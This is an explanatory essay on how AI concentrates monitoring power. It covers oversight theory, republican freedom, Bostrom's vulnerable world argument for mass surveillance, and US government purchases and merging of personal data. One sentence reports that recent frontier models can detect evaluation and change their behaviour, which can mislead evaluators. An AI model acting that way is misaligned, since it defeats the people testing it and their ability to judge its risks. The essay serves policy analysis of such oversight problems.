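# Concentrated control of AI monitoring: how it threatens democratic checks and how it can be divided

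## What monitoring power is and when it counts as concentrated

Monitoring power is a monitor's ability to observe others, judge what it sees and trigger consequences, whether or not it uses that ability. A monitor is an agency, company, auditor or international organisation that uses AI to watch others. When a society appoints some people to watch others, it gives them power that somebody has to watch in turn. Political writers have borrowed a line from the Roman poet Juvenal for this problem: "Who will guard the guards themselves?" AI enlarges the problem because it can read messages, recognise faces and score behaviour in quantities that no human staff could manage.

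### The five steps

Monitoring has five steps, and a different body can hold each of them.

- Access: the legal authority and the technical means to see or inspect something.
- Analysis: the sorting of what comes in, by people or software, into what deserves attention and what does not.
- Judgement: the decision that someone has broken a rule or poses a risk.
- Consequence: the penalty or other action that follows.
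- Recourse: the ability of the watched party to challenge the finding before someone other than the monitor.

In a hypothetical case, a government's security agency uses an AI system to scan the whole civil service's messages for leaks. Anna, an engineer in the transport ministry, writes to a friend at a newspaper and mentions that bridge inspections are running late. The system flags the exchange.

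To get access, the agency needed a law letting it read staff messages and a connection to the ministry's mail server. Parliament could have refused the law, a court could have refused a warrant if the law required one, and the ministry could have refused the connection. The legal barrier may be low. *AI's mass surveillance problem* (Axios, 2026) reported that few US laws limit what the government can do with AI, so a use most people would dislike may still be legal.

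The software does the analysis, and officials set the score at which it raises a flag. Those officials can catch Anna or spare her without knowing that she exists. The company that supplies the model can also forbid this use. Anthropic, an American AI developer, tried to stop the US Defense Department from using its technology for mass domestic surveillance. According to The Hill's *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026), the dispute led to the loss of the company's government contract and a court fight over its designation as a national security threat. A supplier's refusal is a check only while the customer cannot buy elsewhere. Human analysts used to be another check, since some of them could refuse or talk to a superior. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* argues more generally that today's checks and balances on government assume a world that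 depends on human labour.

An investigator reads the flagged exchange and decides whether late inspections are a secret. She is the last person who could notice the software's mistakes, and it will make some. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026), which considers using AI to find officer misconduct in body-camera footage, predicts both false alarms and misses, with more of them when the behaviour is subtler. If the investigator has four hundred flags to clear by Friday, she has too little time to check each one carefully, and the software in effect makes the decision.

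The consequence for Anna is suspension. If only the ministry can suspend its staff, her superiors can refuse, but if the agency can lock her account and withdraw her clearance itself, it doesn't need anyone's approval.

Anna's recourse is a tribunal, which can help her only if it sees the messages, the score and the grounds for the score. Courts do not always see the grounds. COMPAS is a commercial program that estimates how likely a convicted person is to reoffend, and its maker treats the method as a trade secret. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court could not verify the method but let judges keep using the program, provided that it came with written warnings and was never the deciding factor. Rost (2026) observes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that defendants can neither inspect the algorithm nor contest its inputs, except through an ordinary appeal.

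Juvenal's question of who watches the watchmen also applies to the agency itself. Rost borrows three conditions of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens: someone can observe what a body does, a competent forum can make it justify itself, and that forum can impose consequences. For Anna's agency, this means someone outside reads its search logs, can summon its director, and can cut its budget or powers.

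### People, AI companies and states

Anna's case concerns a body that watches people. Other monitors watch AI companies. For example, a regulator or an outside evaluator tests a model, judges its risks and may be able to delay its release. Still others watch states, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does when it inspects nuclear sites.

The five steps are the same in each relation, but the monitor's strength relative to the party it monitors varies. A citizen seldom knows what information an agency holds on her and can withhold little from it. An AI company usually knows far more about its model than the evaluator does, and often decides how much to show. A state can expel inspectors. The main danger in monitoring people is therefore a monitor that is too strong, but when companies or states are monitored, a weak monitor is just as dangerous. So is capture, which means control of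 a monitor by the interest it should watch, or by a government or faction that uses it for its own ends.

The obstacles to monitoring also differ. Rost compared six arrangements, from sentencing tools in US courts to the voluntary safety commitments of leading AI developers. An order to disclose the method would remove most of the secrecy around COMPAS, one of the sentencing tools. But recent frontier models can detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour, so even an evaluator with full access to a model's internal files may be misled.

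One organisation can have several of these relations at once. Regulators watch the large technology companies, which watch their users. De Zwart argues in *Freedom From Domination and Our Technological Predicament* that companies such as Google and Facebook hold arbitrary control over their users, including those who are unaware of it.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

A legislature can monitor its agencies by searching for misbehaviour itself or by responding to complaints from others. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, called these "police patrol" and "fire alarm" oversight. Police patrols usually involve reading documents, commissioning studies, observing in the field and holding hearings (Magazinnik, *Introduction to the American Political Process*). In fire alarm oversight, Congress gives citizens and interest groups the information and legal standing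 to challenge an agency, then responds when they do. The US Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 works partly as a fire alarm because it requires agencies to announce new policies in advance, take comments and keep a public record.

The two political scientists were answering the complaint that Congress neglects oversight because it patrols so little. They replied that alarms suit politicians better, and McCubbins gives the reasons in his paper *Abdication or Delegation?* With alarms, members spend little time looking for trouble, know that whatever reaches them matters to voters, and can take credit for fixing it. Interest groups do most of the work of watching.

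Alarms have weaknesses too. The people who raise them have a stake in the outcome, so their reports are not necessarily credible, as Bawn (1994) points out in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*. In a later model by Arthur Lupia and McCubbins, a legislature can believe complainants who have given something up to complain, would suffer for lying, or are known to want what the legislature wants. Even a credible alarm may achieve nothing. Congress can overrule an American agency by law only if both chambers agree and the president signs, or if they override a veto. McCubbins concludes that an agency can often protect its policy by pleasing just one chamber or the president.

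AI makes patrols cheaper relative to the other method, because most of a patrol's cost is the labour of looking, which software does cheaply. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a dramatic fall in the cost and labour of sustaining surveillance at scale. David Bader, a professor at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told The Hill that building profiles of millions of Americans from billions of data points was once computationally impractical but is now trivial. Truleo, an American company, sells police departments software that reviews all their body-camera footage, a job that takes people a very long time.

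To raise an alarm, somebody also has to learn of the abuse, usually from the inside, accept the risk of dismissal or prosecution, and find a court or committee with the power to act. AI can help that person search the documents and draft the complaint, but it cannot take the risk for them or create a forum to hear it. AI can also raise the risk, because a system that scans for leaks, like the one in Anna's ministry, will find whistleblowers along with spies. Some alarms depend on a single person. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), a post on OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, remarks that the public might never have heard of overreach by the National Security Agency without Edward Snowden, the contractor who leaked its files in 2013.

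This argument is about where the costs fall, and nobody has measured the shift. It also has an exception, because overseers can run cheap patrols too. A parliamentary committee could have software read every search that an agency's staff make, much as Truleo's product reviews police footage. But the committee would need access to the search logs, which the agency keeps. Officers can likewise avoid review by switching off their cameras, and a department that trusts the software may then be more confident in its officers than it should be.

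### Power that nobody uses

Suppose the system reads Anna's messages for ten years and never flags one. Whether she has lost any freedom depends on what freedom is. On the view that Isaiah Berlin made standard in the twentieth century, people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with their choices. Nobody has interfered with Anna's choices, so on this view she is as free as before, even if the agency has invaded her privacy.

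The philosopher Philip Pettit disagrees. He belongs to a school called republicanism, which equates freedom with non-domination. In his words, a person is free when no one else has "the capacity to interfere in their affairs on an arbitrary basis". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* explains the idea with a kindly slave-owner who leaves his slaves alone. If only interference reduced freedom, his slaves would be largely free, and a slave could become freer by learning to humour him. Republicans find both conclusions absurd because the master could start interfering whenever he likes.

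Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, makes the same point using Berlin's image of freedom as a set of open doors. Even when every door is open, there may be a doorkeeper who can shut any of them at will. Anyone who walks through then does so only with the doorkeeper's permission. Pettit calls the doorkeeper's position "standby" control.

The historian Quentin Skinner applied this to surveillance after the Snowden leaks, when openDemocracy added a question on the subject to Richard Marshall's interview with him. William Hague, then British foreign secretary, had told the House of Commons that people who had done nothing wrong had nothing to fear. Skinner answered that a state's mere power to read someone's emails takes away that person's liberty, because it leaves them at the state's mercy. He added that people who know of such a power may start to censor themselves,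 which would be a loss of liberty on Berlin's view too. How much people do this is an empirical question.

Critics from William Paley in 1785 to Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer more recently have replied that non-domination is only an obscure name for security against interference. On their view, Anna has what matters if the agency is very unlikely ever to misuse her messages. Pettit answers that republicans want to make interference unlikely by reducing the master's power, while the critics would settle for a better-natured master. The two sides disagree about an agency with a spotless record and no outside check. In practice they disagree less than it seems, because the record belongs to the people who now run the agency, and someone who cares only about the odds of interference still has to ask who will run it next.

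Non-domination allows monitoring as long as the power to monitor is not arbitrary, a condition republican theorists define in two ways. Some say that power is not arbitrary when effective rules, known to everyone concerned, reliably control it. Others require that the people subject to the power control it themselves, directly or through representatives. An agency can have wide discretion and still meet either standard, as the US Federal Reserve arguably does. Skinner is stricter. He says that only the absence of surveillance can guarantee freedom, but he grants that security may require some. In that case, he asks that people know in advance what the state watches and why, and that the watchers answer to Parliament as well as to the executive.

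The theory has limits as a guide. Under public, well-controlled rules, a community could regulate its members' lives down to the smallest detail without dominating anyone, but few people would want to live there. The amount of monitoring therefore matters independently of who controls it. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues that the theory has its own guards problem: a people strong enough to resist its government is also strong enough to dominate any single citizen. If he is right, no constitution can eliminate domination. Republicans can still compare constitutions, because they hold that non-domination comes in degrees.

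### A test of concentration

Monitoring power is concentrated when few bodies hold access, judgement and consequences, and no other body can replace or check them. This is a lower bar than the one that Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, set for their extreme case, in which a small group disempowers most people and nobody can contest or reverse the result. Nor does meeting it prove an arrangement wrong: the philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that some technologies may be dangerous enough to justify very extensive monitoring. To see how concentrated an arrangement is, put these questions to each of the five steps:

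- How many bodies hold the step, and can any of them carry it out alone?
- Do they depend on one another, or on the same third party, for appointments, money, data or software?
- Can anyone outside remove or overrule them, soon enough to help the party under watch?

Monitoring power is divided when several bodies must act in sequence and nothing happens unless each does its part. McCubbins gives the example of American workplace safety, where Congress originally required one institute to identify a hazard before a separate agency, in another department, could issue a rule about it. Adding agencies that can each act alone does not divide power in this way. If five agencies can each read Anna's messages, judge them and suspend her, she is worse off than with one, because any of the five can end her career. A sequence also protects people only if its members are independent. If Anna's ministry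 and the security agency both rely on the same vendor's score, their decisions rest on a single judgement.

Two of Rost's cases show why the last question matters. The US Food and Drug Administration reviews the safety of medical devices that use AI and can order recalls or withdraw permission to sell. It controls nearly every step of overseeing manufacturers, yet Rost gives it the top grade for accountability because it publishes its decisions and answers to advisory committees and Congress. Control over sentencing software looks far more dispersed, since courts use several competing tools and each state chooses for itself. Rost credits the system for that variety but marks it down on non-domination, because variety doesn't help a defendant who cannot contest the score in front of the judge. The grades are one author's judgement, but the facts behind them are enough to show that the test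 has to start from the position of the person or organisation being monitored.

Adding bodies to the sequence also makes mistakes harder to correct, because anyone whose consent is necessary can block a correction, as McCubbins's account of Congress shows. Where vetoes are placed therefore matters as much as how many there are. Anna is safest when many bodies must agree to suspend her and any one of them can reinstate her.

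## The case for giving monitoring to a few bodies

Requiring consent from many parties protects people like Anna, but it also slows a monitor down, which is a serious drawback when the monitor is trying to stop something that could kill millions of people. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nick Bostrom, 2019) starts from such a case to make the best-known argument for strong central monitoring.

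### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary widely. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall in world output of more than half lasting over a decade.

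The case for surveillance rests mainly on one kind of "black ball", a discovery that makes mass destruction easy. In Bostrom's hypothetical example, anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs are rare because they need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Energy is not the obstacle, since Nielsen (2023) calculates in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that a one-kilotonne explosion releases as much energy as around $50,000 of electricity. The first premise is that some later discovery, perhaps in synthetic biology, will have no such obstacle.

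The second premise is that a few people would use the weapon whatever the penalty. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual" and finds it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million, which would be at least 8,000 people. He estimates that changing the minds of half of them would cut the risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether the weapon would let one person kill a million people or everyone alive, so the number of attackers needed for devastation could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude. If each order is equally likely, halving the residual removes only 0.3 of one order (the base-10 logarithm of 2), which is 10% of a range of three orders and 5% of a range of six.

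Third, Bostrom argues that milder remedies fail in the worst case. Secrecy fails because other scientists will make the same discovery, and a ban on materials fails if everyone already owns them. That leaves preventive policing, in which a state watches its citizens closely enough to stop anyone who starts preparing an attack.

The last premise extends the argument to the whole world. If one release of a pathogen could kill billions, a single state without such policing would endanger all the others, even if it refused the policing because its constitution protects privacy. Bostrom compares that state to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. He concludes that the world would also need a global authority able to make every state comply.

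The argument applies only to some dangers. Bostrom thinks stronger domestic surveillance could make matters worse when states have an incentive to strike first. When harm builds up slowly, as with carbon emissions, governments can punish offenders afterwards and tolerate missing a few.

### What he leaves open

Bostrom says it is an open question whether his hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He does not judge whether mass surveillance or global governance would be good overall, and he says he leaves out most of the case against them. He warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion or let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. He also warns that if an ideology or interest group captured a world government, "it could be game over for political progress", because the rulers might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

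He repeated these reservations in 2019 in *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*, an article in Oxford's student newspaper, Cherwell. He said that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" and conceded that the risks were massive. Still, readers can understandably take him for an advocate, because the paper's summary states that a general defence against cheap mass destruction would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". It also allows that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, one dominant superpower could impose the necessary controls on everyone else. The argument shows at most that the world needs this capacity, and gives no reason to trust whoever holds it.

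### The High-tech Panopticon

To show what intensive surveillance might look like, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" and gives its parts deliberately Orwellian names. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the software sends the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them.

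The system has some protections. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and name tags until an investigation needs them. Software and human supervisors closely monitor the freedom officers. In an endnote, Bostrom suggests sending each suspicious video, with identities removed, to 100 randomly chosen citizens. The authorities would receive the full version only if at least ten of the citizens thought it deserved investigation.

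Watching the officers guards against an officer who spies on his former wife. It does much less to restrain the people in charge, who can decide what the software treats as suspicious. The citizen panel is a better check because it takes part of the judgement away from the organisation that has the access. But neither safeguard lets the wearer appeal to an outside body, and the same organisation still watches, investigates and sends the police. Bostrom offers these details only as an illustration, and a real design would have to add much more.

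He writes that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1% of world GDP, but he doesn't say which measure of GDP he means. The world had about 7.7 billion people in 2019, so the system would have cost $1.08 trillion a year. That was about 1.2% of world GDP at market exchange rates (roughly $88 trillion) and 0.8% at purchasing power parity (roughly $135 trillion), which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. The claim was therefore true only at purchasing power parity, although growth and inflation had brought the market figure down to about 1% by the mid-2020s. Market rates are arguably the fairer measure for cameras and chips, which cost much the same everywhere. The share would also be much higher in poor countries. In a country that produces $500 per person, the system would take 28% of GDP.

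Bostrom gives the $140 as a condition, not as an estimate of what the system would cost. He adds that at that price it would probably save money, because it could nearly eliminate many crimes and reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. But a government would get those savings only by using the system against ordinary crime. The argument from catastrophe supports a much narrower power to stop acts that almost everyone condemns.

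### False alarms

Plotters are so rare that even a very accurate system would flag far more innocent people than guilty ones. Suppose one in every million of the world's 8 billion people is a plotter, or 8,000 people, and the system detects 99% of them. It flags 7,920 plotters and misses 80. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, that is about 8 million innocent people.

| False-alarm rate | Innocent people flagged | Plotters flagged | Innocent people per plotter |
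|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8,000,000 | 7,920 | 1,010 |
| 0.01% | 800,000 | 7,920 | 101 |
| 0.0001% | 8,000 | 7,920 | 1 |

The last column is approximately the false-alarm rate divided by both the share of plotters in the population and the detection rate. If one person in a million is a plotter, the false-alarm rate has to fall to about one in a million before a flagged person is as likely to be guilty as innocent.

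Bostrom predicts that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. A false-alarm rate of 0.01% would produce almost exactly that ratio, and would mean imprisoning 800,000 innocent people.

A flag need not lead to prison, because an officer looks at the video first. Reviewing 8 million flags at ten minutes each would take about 167,000 eight-hour shifts, which a world system could staff. If the officers cleared 99% of the innocent people and kept 99% of the plotters, 80,000 innocent people and 7,841 plotters would remain, about ten innocent people for each plotter. This assumes that the officers' mistakes are independent of the software's, which they will not be if officers trust the software or if both wrongly flag the same harmless behaviour. Citizen panels would be more independent, but they would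 need 800 million viewings, one for every ten people on Earth.

These totals are based on the system assessing each person once. A system that watches continuously assesses people repeatedly, and a daily false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce 8 million false alarms a day.

The 80 missed plotters might destroy 80 cities if nuclear bombs were easy to make. If a pathogen could kill billions in one release, a single missed plotter could cause those deaths, and for that case Bostrom asks for "virtually perfect reliability". Engineers can usually catch more plotters by lowering the score that triggers a flag, but that also flags more innocent people. They also couldn't measure either error rate properly in advance, because there are no recordings of people preparing to use a weapon that nobody has invented. The rates above are only illustrations, but a real system would face the same trade-off.

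### Building the system early

Bostrom argues that, if his hypothesis is right, there may be no time to build a surveillance system after a specific threat appears. In his scenario, a laboratory publishes a result, and a blogger explains how anyone could use it to kill on a huge scale. Governments might then have days or hours to respond, while a reliable surveillance system takes years to build. He therefore considers building the capacity in advance and using only a small part of it until an emergency.

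Bostrom quotes an objection by the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagined compulsory cameras in homes that officials could activate only with a warrant. Even after years of scrupulous use, Sanchez wrote, such a system would be hard to dismantle and too powerful in the wrong hands. Bostrom accepts that he is describing "turnkey totalitarianism", but answers that designers could reduce the danger by requiring several independent parties to consent before the system operates. He adds that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one begun in a crisis. He thinks the protection might be worth it even if the overall risk of totalitarianism rose.

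Requiring consent conflicts with the reason for building early. If an emergency leaves only hours to act, the independent parties must decide within hours, perhaps on evidence too dangerous to share widely. They would find it hard to refuse a request they could not check. Those who hope to forestall a worse project also depend on the careful one taking its place. Bostrom concedes in an endnote that even a system that works as intended might inspire others without the same democratic safeguards.

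Even on standby, a monitoring system that can start within hours needs a tag on every neck, a working network and trained staff. Its software also needs testing on real people, which means turning the system on. On Pettit's view of freedom, people lose some of their freedom even while the system is off, because somebody else can turn it on, and a later government may inherit that power. Some of this machinery already exists. Ball (2026) reports in *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* that the technology for observation on an industrial scale is in widespread use.

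The point about timing is still good, and it applies to any defence that takes years to build. It is most persuasive for defences that a government cannot easily use against its citizens, such as the better air filters that Bostrom also recommends.

### Objections and replies

A critic writing in *on the vulnerable world hypothesis* doubts that enough people want a catastrophe. Terrorists usually have some further goal, so governments can sometimes negotiate with them. Cults that want destruction for its own sake are fewer and probably less competent. The critic adds that people can already do terrible things, but the worst of them still haven't happened.

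Part of the reply follows from the definition of a black ball. If the weapon is easy enough to use, competence hardly matters, and a tiny fraction of 8 billion people could cause a catastrophe. Bostrom also points out that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda sought nuclear and biological weapons. Still, his figure of one in a million is a guess, and the historical record cannot confirm or refute it because no weapon that cheap and destructive has ever been available.

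The same critic suggests narrower controls, such as restricting materials, withholding some research from publication and screening the people who have access to either. Bostrom favours several such measures as first steps, including licences for amateur biologists, background checks for some laboratory staff, and a few closely monitored companies that make DNA to order, so that customers do not need their own synthesis machines.

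Starting with people who work with the most dangerous pathogens would keep the number of false alarms manageable. If there are 100,000 of them, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would flag 100 innocent people, compared with 8 million if everyone in the world were monitored. The ratio of innocent people to plotters among those flagged would be no better unless plotters seek out such jobs, but investigators can interview a hundred people properly.

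Bostrom replies that narrow controls protect against only some black balls, and perhaps only for a few years until the technique becomes easy. So the dispute depends on whether there is a weapon that requires nothing scarce. Nielsen calls the optimistic answer, that there is none, the "Friendly World Hypothesis". He observes that people's views depend heavily on their professional background, and that no ordinary test can decide a question about all possible technologies.

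In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes mapping the space of possible technologies so that researchers can foresee and avoid the dangerous ones. A map could guide narrow controls but would not enforce them, and Bostrom warns that risk assessment can itself spread dangerous information.

Ćirković also argues that the apocalyptic residual can grow. Totalitarian rule embitters people, so surveillance that drifts towards totalitarianism could produce more of the attackers it is supposed to stop. His main illustration is Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after Red Guards kill her father. A novel is weak evidence for how large the effect would be. By Bostrom's logarithmic reasoning, doubling the residual would also raise the risk only slightly, but surveillance would still have to prevent enough attacks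 to offset that increase.

Lasting totalitarianism is the more serious worry. The critic argues that worldwide surveillance would give its operators the means to stay in power and a constant temptation to widen its use, since watching for one more offence takes little extra effort once the cameras are in place. *From Democracies to Autocracies* describes how surveillance supports predictive policing, which lets a regime act against its opponents before they do anything. Preventing a secret attack requires much the same tools. The critic also expects that, even with honest operators and democratic consent, people would think less freely under constant observation and governments would neglect other defences because they felt safe.

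Bostrom does not deny these dangers, but replies that they must be weighed against the chance of devastation. Neither he nor the critic puts a probability on either side, so the comparison remains a matter of judgement. Nielsen would rather improve the options, and proposes research into "provably beneficial surveillance", which would suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's. By "provable" he means very strong guarantees, not a mathematical proof of the whole system. He is hopeful because most existing surveillance systems have little outside oversight or competition, which leaves obvious improvements untried. He has not yet offered a design. He also says that surveillance naturally tends towards monopoly much more than computation does, and a monopoly would make the guarantees harder to enforce.

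### Ordinary reasons for having few monitors

There are practical reasons to keep the number of monitors small even for most monitoring, which has nothing to do with the end of civilisation. One is that few people can judge whether an experiment with a virus or a new AI model is dangerous. Bostrom notes that most scientific communities lack expertise in security and risk assessment. One body with thirty specialists can cover more fields than ten bodies with three each, and its staff can check one another's work.

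Secrets are also safer with fewer holders. As an illustration, if each body that holds a company's files had a 2% chance of leaking them in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be 2% with one body, about 10% with five and 33% with twenty. Leaks matter most when the files are dangerous, as with instructions for making a pathogen.

A single monitor can also apply the same standard to everyone. Ten monitors with different rules may reach different verdicts on the same conduct, and more paperwork adds to the burden on those they monitor. The drawback of a single standard is that if it is bad, it is bad everywhere, and there is no better one in use to compare it with.

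Finally, having many monitors lets the watched party shop for a lenient one. Bostrom gives an example from biosecurity, where rules differ between countries and people with bad intentions can look for the weakest. A company that chooses its own auditor has the same opportunity. Suppose each of five auditors has a 10% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe product, and their mistakes are independent. A company that may try all five and publish only the best result has a 41% chance of getting an unsafe product passed. With one compulsory auditor the chance is 10%, and if all five must approve, it is one in 100,000. One compulsory auditor is therefore better than a free choice among five, but five compulsory auditors are much better than one, if the company can afford them and they judge independently.

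These reasons apply to different steps of monitoring. Scarce expertise is a reason to pool the analysis, and secrecy is a reason to limit access. Consistency requires a common standard of judgement, which several bodies could apply. None of these reasons justifies letting the body that finds a violation also impose the penalty and hear the appeal.

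## How a few agencies and companies come to see so much

Agencies can watch a population by combining records that other people collected for other reasons. This is cheaper than building anything like Bostrom's network of neck tags, which no government has done. A weather app stores its users' locations, a tax office stores addresses, and a town puts up cameras to find stolen cars. An agency buys or borrows these records, matches them to named people, searches and ranks the results, and passes some of the names to an officer who can act on them.

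AI can make each stage cheaper. During collection, it turns video, speech and photographs into searchable text. It can match records that have no identifying number in common, for instance by comparing faces, and rank millions of people by how closely they fit a description. It can then write the summary that an officer reads. Each stage can also add errors, and people at later stages rarely see enough to correct them. For example, an officer who receives a name and a score can't tell that a clerk mistyped a date of birth decades earlier.

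### Buying location data

Resch's *Surveillance for Sale* describes two routes by which a phone's location reaches the US government. In the first, data brokers pay app developers to include code that reports where the phone is. In the second, an automated auction offers an app's advertising space to many bidders within milliseconds. The offer may include the phone's coordinates and advertising identifier, and bidders can keep that information even if they lose. Larger firms combine data from many such sources. One of them, Gravy Analytics, owned a subsidiary called Venntel that sold location data to federal agencies.

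Customs and Border Protection and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) have bought from Venntel. FBI director Kash Patel confirmed in early 2026 that the bureau buys Americans' location data, according to a Senate speech in the Congressional Record (2026). The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to permit AI analysis of commercial bulk data on Americans, including their web browsing, according to a New York Times report cited in EPIC's *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*.

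The records usually contain an advertising identifier rather than a name, but a phone's location at night is a good clue to who owns it. A social media account can be as easy to identify. Ball notes that using it once to log in to a delivery service may be enough to link it to a real name and home address. These links can be wrong. Two people who share a flat have almost the same location records at night, and the records from a borrowed phone can suggest that its owner was in places he never visited.

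American law treats buying such data differently from demanding it. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government generally needs a warrant to make phone companies hand over a customer's past locations. In *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026), it extended constitutional protection to location records that Google held, even for a short period. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Neither case involved a purchase, and Resch found no court that had squarely decided whether an agency needs a warrant to buy data that it would need a warrant to demand.

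FEDagent's *FBI Resumes Buying Commercial Data Renewing Debate Over Warrantless Surveillance* quotes a defender of the practice, who argues that the FBI should be free to buy anything that any other person can buy. But other buyers cannot compare the data with police files or arrest anyone. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, argue that after *Chatrie* it makes little sense for the warrant requirement to depend on whether the government paid for the data. They doubt that courts will settle the matter soon, because agencies buy in secret and people cannot challenge purchases they don't know about. The Court ruled in *Chatrie* more than seven years after the warrant was issued. The Government Surveillance Reform Act, a bipartisan bill, would ban such purchases without a warrant, but Congress has not passed it.

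### Merging government records

Governments already hold much of the data they might want to buy, but it is spread across separate offices. The US Privacy Act of 1974 grew out of public anger at 1960s proposals for a single federal data centre. It generally stops agencies from sharing a person's records without consent. The exceptions include uses compatible with the purpose for which an agency collected the records. Agencies must also announce a new use at least 30 days ahead and take comments. A 1988 amendment requires a written agreement before agencies match their databases by computer.

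*Resisting the Menace of Federal Data Consolidation* (Schwartz and Trujillo, 2026) describes three waves of federal data merging since early 2025. The first came with the Department of Government Efficiency, President Trump's cost-cutting team. Next, agencies began sharing data with ICE. The government then tried to use merged records to remove people from state voter rolls. Schwartz and Trujillo work for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns against such sharing, but court records support much of their account.

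The voter checks use SAVE, a system the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has long run to confirm immigration status. In May 2025, DHS connected it to Social Security records and let states check many people at once. The Supreme Court's opinion in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026) describes the process. A state uploads a voter's name, date of birth and full or partial Social Security number. SAVE sends these to the Social Security Administration, which looks for a match and returns the person's citizenship status to DHS. The state then learns either that the voter is a citizen or that it should try again with more information. If SAVE still cannot confirm citizenship, the state must ask the voter for proof.

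None of this needs advanced AI, and the errors come mostly from the records. In *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that the agencies knew their citizenship data was unreliable and that states had cancelled citizens' registrations because of it. The Washington Times (2026) reported that a quarter of the voters SAVE flagged in Travis County, Texas, had already proved their citizenship. The county's true share of false alarms could be higher, since some of the other flagged voters may also have been citizens.

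The district court struck down the new system in June 2026. In its *Emergency motion for an immediate administrative stay and stay pending appeal* (2026), the government attributed some of the alleged harm to "the independent decisions of state officials". On this argument, DHS only supplies an answer and the state that removes the voter is responsible, but the state can reply that it relied on DHS. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the ruling in *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026), but the Supreme Court ruled six to three for the government on 25 September. SAVE can therefore still be used to check voters for now, as CBS News reported in *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database*.

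Tax records have had more protection. Asher-Schapiro (2025) reported in *The IRS Is Building a Vast System* that DHS had asked the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for more than 7 million home addresses. The agency's chief counsel, Andrew De Mello, refused because the request did not comply with the law, and he lost his post two days later. An IRS engineer who had seen the plans for an automated system thought it was extremely likely to supply wrong addresses. If only 2% of 7 million addresses were wrong, immigration officers would have 140,000 incorrect ones.

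A federal judge later found that the IRS had broken the law more than 40,000 times. The IRS had handed over addresses even when ICE typed random digits as the postcode, according to the Courthouse News report *DC Circuit Rules IRS Data Sharing Plan with ICE Unlawful* (2026). In September 2026 an appeals court upheld an order blocking the sharing, which it found likely to be illegal (Law360, *DC Circ. Affirms Injunction Against IRS-ICE Data Sharing*). But a judge in New York declined to stop the health department from sharing aid recipients' details with DHS, because the nonprofits that sued had not shown irreparable harm (Law360, *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info*). Protection therefore varies by database, and a person whose address is protected at the IRS may still have it shared through a benefit claim.

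### Searching what they hold

For a long time, the sheer quantity of data protected people. Ball, who reported on the Snowden leaks, recalls that the National Security Agency struggled to show Congress any success from its mass collection. After spending billions of dollars, it could point only to finding one $8,500 donation to a Somali terrorist group. The agency collected far more than its staff could analyse, and language models can now do much of that reading.

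Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act authorizes one of the largest American collections of communications. It lets agencies require US communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad, and there were 349,823 targets in 2025. The database also includes messages that Americans send to those targets, and the FBI can search it for those Americans without a warrant. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) gives the FBI's own count of such searches, which fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024 and rose to 7,413 in 2025. Congress wrote the FBI's internal approval rules into law in 2024. The drop suggests that internal rules can restrain staff, although the officials who approve searches also work for the FBI. The count would become less informative if software read the whole database and flagged names without an agent typing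 a query.

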